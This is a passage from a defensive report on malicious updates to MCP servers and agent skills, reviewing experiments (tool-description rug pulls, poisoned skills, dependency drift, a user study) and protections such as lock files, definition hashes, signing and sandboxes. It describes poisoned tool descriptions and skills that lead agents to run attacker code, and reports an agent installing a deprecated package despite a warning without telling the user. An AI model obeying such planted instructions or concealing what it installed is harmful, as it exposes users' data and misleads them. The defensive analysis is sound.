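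Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with this problem. That suggests the lab was not unusual, although administrators who talk to a security company about MCP are not a random sample.

Corelight notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that distribute them. One company that runs an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

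### Five servers with frozen dependencies

Corelight then tested whether it could stop the changes. It pinned five servers to an exact state of their source code, installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, and turned off update checks. The assistant started the installed programs directly, so no launcher could build a new copy.

Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times. Each time, the list of installed packages matched the list from the day of installation.

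Two weeks is a short test, but long enough to reveal the earlier problem. At one build every 44 hours, an unfrozen server would have had seven or eight new builds in that time. The comparison would have been stronger if Corelight had also reported results from an unfrozen copy running alongside the five. The result is still convincing because a program that starts from files already on the disk does not need to fetch new packages.

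Package lists can match even when something has changed. They record only the names and versions of software on the workstation, so they would not show that someone had edited a file there. If a frozen server calls an outside service or reads a web page, the content it receives can still change, as it did in AIR's test.

Freezing a server protects it from new malicious versions but also keeps the faults in its old packages. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Most people who use an assistant for email will not do that much work.

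Pinning can also fail inside the program that is supposed to enforce it. AIR reported in September 2026 that four major coding agents could install code that differed from the plugin version a marketplace had reviewed and pinned.

### A test server in three directories

Song and colleagues also tested whether public directories would reject a suspicious server. They wrote a weather server with a harmless function that stood in for malicious code, and they disclosed in the documentation that the server simulated an attack. In 2025 they submitted it to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, three directories that each listed thousands of servers at the time.

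All three accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The researchers removed it from all three after the study.

The label is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because the function did no harm and a scanner that searched for dangerous operations would have been right to find none. The stronger result is that no person or program acted on the documentation, which a reviewer could have read in a minute. The test also used only one server, submitted once to each directory. Directories may have improved since then, though the security company OX Security reported in 2026 that nine of 11 MCP registries accepted its trial server (*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*).

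Neither test involved an update. A directory that accepts a server with an open warning in its first version seems unlikely to catch a subtle change in a later one. Researchers could check this directly by repeating the test with a second version.

### Whether people can recognise a malicious server

If directories do not filter servers, users have to judge for themselves. Song and colleagues built an imitation marketplace with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and recruited 20 people through universities, research institutes and personal referrals. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 12 servers.) Eighteen of the 20 had some familiarity with MCP, and six worked in security. The participants did three tasks:

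- **Choosing without a warning.** They picked servers for an assistant that would plan a trip. Fifteen of the 20 picked at least one malicious server.
- **Searching after a warning.** The researchers told them that four of the servers were malicious and asked which. One person found all four, and eight found none.
- **Explaining the attacks.** The researchers identified the four servers and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly, and only one person explained the server that turned malicious after an update.

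The first result depends heavily on how many of the site's servers were malicious. Participants picked about three servers each. Picking three of the 13 at random would have given them a 71% chance of including a malicious one, close to the 75% that the study found. Participants who had not been warned were therefore no better than chance at avoiding malicious servers. In a marketplace where one server in 100 was malicious, three random picks would include a malicious one only about 3% of the time.

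The warning helped little. Participants found an average of 1.15 of the four malicious servers, while someone who named four servers at random would find about 1.2. This comparison is rough because participants may have named more or fewer than four. The six people who worked in security did clearly better, finding 2.2 on average compared with 0.7 for the other 14, although one of the six found none.

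Most participants (14 of the 20) searched mainly by reading the source code. Reading the code is a sensible way to find a server that is already malicious, but it can't reveal an update that doesn't exist yet.

The interviews give reason for caution about relying on clients that ask for approval again after every change. Nine participants said they had stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five had switched on automatic approval. A security specialist, the only participant to find all four malicious servers, said that checking became troublesome and that the usual response was then to approve everything. Another prompt would have protected these people only if it looked different from the ones they were used to ignoring.

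At least 14 participants also said that signs such as star ratings and verified icons made them more trusting. AIR relied on the same kind of trust when it placed its skill in a popular collection.

With 20 participants, the percentages are uncertain. The participants also knew the marketplace was a simulation, so they had less reason to be careful than someone connecting a real email account. On the other hand, most knew more about software than ordinary assistant users do.

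### Feasibility and frequency

The experiments cover different parts of the path from a malicious change to actual harm.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs, 2025 | The tool's description | The tool's name and the user's approval | A demonstration on Cursor |
| AIR, 2026 | A web page that the skill cited | The skill's installed files | Real users, without their knowledge |
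| Corelight, 2026 | The server's dependencies | The server's version and settings | A workstation in a company lab |
| Song and colleagues' user study, 2025 | Nothing during the test | The 13 servers on the site | An imitation marketplace |

A check that works for one row can miss another. Comparing tool descriptions would have exposed Invariant's change but not AIR's. A lock file would have kept Corelight's server unchanged but would not have affected a description sent from a remote machine.

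The experiments are good evidence that these changes can reach users. They can't show how often publishers make malicious ones, because Invariant and AIR chose to play the attacker and Corelight observed ordinary updates. The yearly risk from one tool depends on three factors:

chance that the tool turns malicious × chance that the change reaches the user × chance that the attack then works

Suppose a tool has a 0.5% chance of turning malicious in a year, the invented figure from the earlier example. If the attacker changes the tool's description, the yearly risk of a successful attack is 0.32%, assuming the client always accepts the change and the model obeys it 64% of the time. If the attacker instead puts malicious code in a dependency for six hours, the risk is 0.07%, assuming the code has a 14% chance of reaching Corelight's workstation and works whenever it runs.

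The first result probably understates the risk for a tool in daily use, because the model reads the malicious description again in each session. If sessions were independent and the attack had a 64% chance of success in each, the chance of at least one success in three sessions would be about 95%. GPT-4o's 30 refusals in a row suggest that real sessions are not fully independent.

Better experiments could make the second and third factors more precise, but both risks would still be proportional to the invented 0.5%. If the true figure were 0.05%, both would be a tenth as large.

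## Protections against a malicious update

Users can limit which changes reach their machines and what the changed code can do there, but they can't stop a publisher from turning malicious. Most protections prevent changes to only one part of a tool, so an attacker can still change the other parts.

| Measure | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The release of the main package | Dependencies, and anything the tool fetches while it runs |
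| Lock file with hashes | The exact files of the package and its dependencies | Anything the tool fetches while it runs |
| Hash of the tool definition | The text and input format that the user approved | The code behind the definition |
| Pin on a remote host | The address that the client contacts | Everything on the machine at that address |
| Trusted publishing and provenance | The repository and automated job that a package comes from | The code in that repository |
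| Installation delay | The minimum age of new code | Code whose fault nobody finds in time |
| Private registry | The versions that a company has approved | Remote services, and faults that reviewers miss |
| Sandbox | The files and connections that a tool can use | How the tool uses the access it has |

### Version pins and lock files

A user who pins the email server to version 1.0.0 keeps that version until someone edits the setting, even if the publisher releases a malicious version 1.0.1. Whether the files behind a pinned version can change depends on the package registry. npm does not let a publisher replace the files of a published version, but PyPI lets a publisher add files to an existing release, so a malicious build of ctx could share the original's version number. The owner of a container can move its tag to a different image, so Chi recommends pinning containers by digest, written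 as `@sha256:` followed by the hash.

Pinning `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have protected people already using that version, because version 1.0.16 added the hidden recipient. Anyone who first installed and pinned version 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious code.

A lock file pins the version of every dependency. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it differs from the recorded hash. A project with a lock file from before 5 October 2018 would have kept the earlier version of `flatmap-stream` when the malicious one appeared.

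The lock file helps only if the launcher uses it, and Corelight found in tests that `uvx` did not. npm has a similar problem because developers can't include `package-lock.json` in a published package, so users who start the server with `npx` never receive it. Corelight's more dependable method is to install the server once from a lock file and start the installed program directly.

A lock file records the versions that were available when someone created it, so one created during an attack preserves the malicious version. If a company lets an automated system accept every new version and rewrite the lock file, the file gives little protection against malicious updates, though it remains a good record of what changed.

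### Hashes of tool definitions

A client can apply the same idea to the text that the model reads:

1. The client receives a tool's definition and puts its fields in a standard order, so that differences in layout don't matter.
2. It computes a hash of the name, description and input format.
3. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the hash with the identity of the server. The server's identity matters because two servers can offer tools with the same name.
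4. The client repeats the calculation each time it receives the tool list.
5. If the hash has changed, the client withholds the new definition from the model, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends this kind of renewed consent and compares it to a phone that asks again when an app wants new permissions. The comparison holds only if the user can see the whole definition. An attacker can hide instructions in invisible Unicode characters, so the client has to reveal or reject them before asking for approval.

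Checks for changed tools are weakest at the first approval. In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), the AI company Workloft describes a system that hashes its tools every day and concedes that a tool poisoned before the first scan would become the trusted baseline. Changes can also go undetected between scans. If the scan runs at 04:00 and a tool's description changes at 05:00, agents could follow the new text for 23 hours. Checking the description inside the client, before the model reads it, avoids that delay.

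Asking users to consent again also takes their attention. The 39 packages that Ameur and colleagues studied had 565 updates in about 21 months, or roughly 0.7 per package per month. At that rate, a company with 30 such servers would see about 21 updates a month, and 21 prompts if every update changed a definition and the client asked once per update. If the client asked separately about each changed tool, there would be about 73 prompts a month, based on the 2,004 changed definitions in the study. Nine of the 20 participants in Song and colleagues' study had stopped reading prompts closely, so a client should combine the changes into one prompt and highlight the differences.

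A scanner could help decide which changes need a person's attention. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested one that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It wrongly flagged nine of 125 ordinary descriptions (7%), six of which merely named another tool on the same server. Workloft's scanner flagged none of 42 real tools and caught all 20 poisoned ones that the company had planted. With only 42 real tools tested, its true rate of false alarms could still be about 7%, by the rule of three.

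Even a perfect check of this kind would have missed `postmark-mcp`, because the hidden recipient was in the server's code, not in the tool's definition.

### ETDI: signed definitions and permissions

A hash reveals that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding the publisher's signature. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP that works as follows:

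1. The publisher creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. Clients get the public key from a trusted source, such as a key registry.
2. The publisher writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, then signs all of it.
3. The client checks the signature. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block it.
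4. The user reviews the tool and its permissions. After approval, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. When the client next receives the definition, it compares the two versions. A higher version number requires new approval. If the number is the same but the content has changed, the client records possible tampering and asks the user again. For a lower number, the client follows a policy set in advance.

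If someone takes over a server but doesn't have the publisher's private key, the signature stops them from changing the definition unnoticed. A dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious version. The user then gets a prompt, which helps only if the definition reveals the problem.

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose operator changes the code to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The tool is still labeled version 1.0. ETDI's rules require a new version when a tool's function changes, but a client can check only the definition it receives. If the operator doesn't change the definition, the signature and hash still match. ETDI can also include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. This hash reveals a changed interface, but the wallpaper tool could steal files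 without changing its interface.

The declared permissions would stop the theft only if something enforced them. The paper suggests combining OAuth, which lets an app use an account without its password, with a policy program that checks each call against details such as the user, the time and the purpose. These controls work for services that check OAuth tokens or consult the policy program, but they don't by themselves prevent a local program from opening files on the user's disk.

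Bhatt and colleagues published working code but support their security claims with arguments rather than attack tests. They acknowledge that publishers would have to protect signing keys, that remote policy checks would slow calls, and that users would need clear approval screens. Few clients have a reason to require signatures until many publishers provide them, and publishers gain little from signing until clients check.

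### What MCP has adopted

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification has no equivalent of ETDI. A tool definition can include a name, title, description, icons, input and output formats, and notes about the tool's behaviour. It has no standard field for a version, hash or signature, and the specification does not require new approval after a change.

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 36 accepted or final proposals in spring 2026, none of them about signing or hashing tool definitions. One open proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. It had not entered the specification by 1 May, according to *ADR-004* (2026), in which the vendor MCP Hangar explains its decision to build the feature anyway. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The project's normal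 schedule requires proposals for that version to be final by mid-January.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a separate proposal from outside the project, describes signed tool definitions and messages. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard. This version expired in September 2026.

The official registry records hashes for some package files but not for tool definitions. In early 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that MCP clients did not alert users when tool definitions changed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* reported in July that clients still did not check for such changes. Neither paper rules out exceptions among the many MCP clients.

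Companies can add the check with separate software. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a hash of each tool's description and input format, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues list MCP-Scan, a program that pins trusted tools before an agent runs them. These products help companies that know they need them, but they don't change the default for someone who only installs an assistant and an email server.

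### Trusted publishing and provenance

npm and PyPI offer trusted publishing, which protects the step before a package reaches users. As with ClawHub's stricter publishing option, the owner names one repository and one workflow, and the registry checks the job's identity token against both. The registry then issues a short-lived publishing credential.

A worm that searches a developer's laptop will therefore find no permanent publishing token for that package. But the owner has to turn off other ways to publish. The attackers who altered num2words stole a login and then created new tokens. Trusted publishing would not have stopped them if the account still accepted such tokens.

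A provenance attestation is a signed record that links a package's hash to the source code and automated job that produced it. npm and PyPI can display this record beside the package. An attestation would have helped with event-stream, where the malicious code existed on npm but not on GitHub. A reviewer would have known which source code to compare with the package. A version without an attestation would also have stood out if earlier versions had one.

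The record proves where a package was built, but it doesn't prove that the author is honest. If Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, added its invoice-stealing line to the public repository, the malicious version would still have a valid attestation. Attackers used genuine GitHub jobs to publish the fake `paperclip-ai` package and to spread Mini Shai-Hulud in May 2026.

Even so, a change in provenance is a useful warning. If fifteen releases of a server came from one workflow and the sixteenth came from somewhere else, a client could hold back the new version until someone had looked at it.

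### When to check a tool again

A registry or company that reviews tools has to decide which ones to review again. Bharti found that choosing the tools that have changed most often works poorly for descriptions in the official MCP Registry. The study ranked servers by their past changes and selected the top 5%. That group contained only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed later. It contained about 10% of all servers with changed descriptions, because roughly half of those servers were new and had no history to rank.

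Past changes helped to predict later ones. Among servers present throughout the study, 13.8% of those whose description changed in the first half had a change in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 5% of servers had any earlier change when Bharti made the first ranking, so there was almost no useful information for ranking servers below the top 5%.

A malicious publisher can easily avoid such a ranking by leaving a tool unchanged until the attack. Bharti instead recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole catalogue at regular intervals. For about 19,000 servers, hash changes trigger about 39 checks a day. A weekly sweep adds about 2,700 a day, and a monthly one about 630. The sweep covers new servers and limits how long a missed change can go unchecked.

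Results from Bharti's own scanner show that an expiry date on each review is not enough. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that publishers had replaced, but only 13 of those verdicts had expired. About half of the 747 were already out of date when issued because the scanner had used an old copy of the registry. Bharti now marks a verdict as stale when the hash no longer matches, and the scanner does not issue verdicts from a registry copy more than 24 hours old.

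These figures cover only the registry's short descriptions. The principle also applies to tool definitions and code, but reviewing 39 software releases takes far more work than checking 39 short descriptions.

### A seven-day installation delay

Some installers can ignore versions that are less than a chosen number of days old. The setting is `minimumReleaseAge` in pnpm, an npm-compatible installer, and `exclude-newer` in uv, the program behind `uvx`. The table shows how a seven-day delay would have affected three of the recent attacks.

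| Case | Harmful version appeared | Detection or removal | First installation after a seven-day delay | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Browser Use package on PyPI | 13 July 2026 | Reported in under two hours | 20 July | None, if the report leads to a block |
| `postmark-mcp` on npm | 17 September 2025 | Gone by 25 September | 24 September | Up to about a day |
| Paperclip look-alike skills | 11 July 2026 | Removed on 2 August | 18 July | 15 days |

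The Browser Use package was malicious from its first release, not through an update, but it is a good example of fast detection. The seven-day delay gives defenders time to turn a malware report into a block. Blocking matters because downloads of this package continued until 26 July. An installer that waited seven days but ignored malware reports could have fetched the package if PyPI was still offering it.

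A seven-day delay would have been slightly too short for `postmark-mcp`. Eight days would probably have protected all its users, although the reports don't give exact hours. Even a two-week delay would not have stopped the Paperclip skills. The calculation also assumes that a client could measure the age of each change to a skill. Even then, the delay would not have applied to the program that the skill told agents to download from the attacker's server.

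A delay also has to cover dependencies. Version 3.3.6 of event-stream was almost a month old when it began to fetch the malicious version of `flatmap-stream`, so a delay on event-stream alone would not have blocked it.

Waiting to install an update helps only if someone else examines the new version during the delay. Koi's monitoring software and Zenity Labs' test environment could do this without waiting for victims. But developers found the event-stream and XZ Utils attacks because they were using the software. If everyone waited seven days, such discoveries would also come about seven days later, and the delay would lose much of its value. An attacker can also outlast the waiting period by keeping malicious code inactive, as the buyer of the WordPress plugins did for eight months.

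The same delay holds back security fixes. A company can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but it should require someone other than the publisher to confirm them, because an attacker can describe any release as a security fix.

### Private registries

A company can require its staff to install tools from a private registry, where a reviewer examines each new version before anyone can use it. Version 1.0.0 of the email server stays available while version 1.0.1 waits for approval. An installation delay, by contrast, releases a new version automatically after a set time.

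The private registry works only if it stores the approved files and their dependencies. A catalogue that lists approved names but sends users to npm for the packages leaves the same gap as a public registry. The organisation also has to prevent staff from bypassing the private registry, for example by pasting an `npx` command from a website into their assistant's settings.

MCP Hangar applies the same process to tool definitions. A new hash starts as pending, and an administrator approves or rejects it. The company considered accepting the first hash automatically but decided against it as a security risk. Administrators can record, warn about or block unapproved changes, so they can measure how much disruption blocking would cause before they turn it on.

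The main drawback is the labour required. At the rate in Ameur and colleagues' sample, 30 servers would produce about 21 releases to review each month. Updates to the servers' dependencies would add many more. A large bank could employ people for this, but a ten-person company would probably have to approve fewer tools or pay someone else to review them.

### Sandboxes and limited permissions

The protections above are meant to keep malicious code out, while a sandbox limits the damage if it gets in. For a local email server, the sandbox could let the server connect to the email service and access one credential, but block the user's documents, SSH keys and all other internet addresses. A malicious dependency could still run, but it couldn't read most of the user's secrets or send them to its author.

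That would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`. It sent its hidden copies through Postmark's own service, which the tool needed to work. A separate limit on the account, such as a rule that allows messages only to approved recipients, might have helped. The rule has to run outside the tool, because code that adds a hidden recipient can also ignore its own restrictions.

A sandbox around each MCP server also gives little protection against a malicious skill. The Paperclip skills contained instructions for the agent itself to download and run a program, so the restrictions needed to apply to the agent. If the agent had been unable to open new internet addresses or read files outside its project, the program could have done much less damage.

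Strict limits can break useful tools. A coding agent often has to install packages and run commands, while an email assistant has to read a private inbox that strangers can send messages to. Users who face repeated errors may grant full access to finish their work. Restrictions are easiest to maintain for tools with one narrow task, so several small tools can be safer than one that does everything.

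### Removal from users' machines

Once someone discovers a malicious update, the fastest remedy would be to disable every installed copy, as Google did with The Great Suspender. MCP clients could do something similar without deleting files. Before starting a server, a client could check a trusted registry and block any version marked as malicious. For a remote server, the client could stop connecting.

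Clients that check the registry's removal list before starting a tool need a rule for when the registry is unavailable. If they start the tool anyway, an attacker can try to block the lookup. If they refuse, an outage could stop thousands of people from working. Clients could limit both problems by using a recent saved copy of the list for a day or so.

The power to disable software is also dangerous. A mistaken removal could interrupt a business, and an attacker who controlled the removal list could disable security tools. Signing the list and publishing a record of every removal would make abuse easier to discover, and users could be allowed to appeal or override a decision.

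Removal doesn't undo an attack, so someone would still have to replace stolen passwords and clean the infected computers. A company that manages its employees' computers can do this centrally, but most home users would need clear instructions from the client's maker.

### The cost of frozen software

Blocking or delaying new versions can also keep a known weakness in place. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that the security company Glow found coding agents installing deprecated MCP servers, which their maintainers no longer recommend or repair. Since July 2025, npm had recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages that Glow counted.

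Four high-severity flaws turned up in these servers. The most serious was in a server that controls a web browser. A malicious web page or message could lead an agent to run any command on the user's computer, even though the user had approved only web browsing. The maintainers had archived the server in May 2025 and told Glow that they would not fix the flaw. Glow had seen no attacks that used it.

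Glow examined only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have taken the old package's name from its training data. Because of how the sessions were selected, this figure doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake. The download count is also not a count of users.

The maintainers stopped updating these servers, so no newer version contains a fix and removing a version pin would not help. Users have to replace the server. The research still shows how a harmless tool can become dangerous without changing, and why a company needs to review its pinned tools even when their publishers release no updates.

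Automatic vulnerability checks can miss the flaws because they had no entries in the standard public catalogue, and a server started with `npx` may not appear in a project's list of dependencies. Warnings do not always work either. In one session, an agent looked up the package, saw a deprecation warning, and installed the package anyway without telling the user.

A sensible compromise is to pin every tool that can reach private data, check daily for known flaws and abandoned packages, and test urgent fixes without the usual delay. Ordinary updates can wait for a regular review. A tool with no credentials and a strict sandbox could update automatically, because a malicious version would have little to steal. Nobody can calculate the ideal delay, because nobody has measured how often updates are malicious.

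### What remains possible for remote servers

A user can't pin a remote server's code or keep an old copy of it, but the client can pin the server's address. Kraishan recommends that clients remember the host they first connected to and alert the user if it changes, and that the registry treat such a move as a major release that requires new consent. This would cause few interruptions. Among servers with several versions, Kraishan found that 4.2% moved in eleven months. Even if all remote servers moved at that rate, a company with 30 of them would see about one move in that time.

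Pinning a server's address doesn't detect new code on the same machine, or a stranger who has registered the operator's expired domain. A client could also remember the server's cryptographic key and treat a new key as a warning.

Hashing the tool definitions also works for remote servers if the client computes the hash itself. EDITED's *Versioning & breaking changes* describes a remote service that publishes a hash of its whole tool catalogue. The hash helps customers notice ordinary changes, even to tools they have no permission to use. But a dishonest operator could publish the old hash with a new catalogue, or change the code without changing the catalogue.

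Some operators could prove which program they run. Certain processors can sign a hash of the software they have loaded, and a client could compare that hash with the hash of a reviewed version. The operator would need suitable hardware and have to let someone examine the code. The proof would not cover other services or databases the program relied on.

For most remote tools, the best protection is to limit what the operator receives. An access token could allow the email server to send messages but not read the inbox, and the user could cancel the token at the email service without the operator's help. The email service's log of recipients could reveal a hidden copy that the tool left out of its confirmation. If these limits don't protect sensitive data well enough, a company can ask for a version of the server to run on its own machines, where it can pin the code and review each update.
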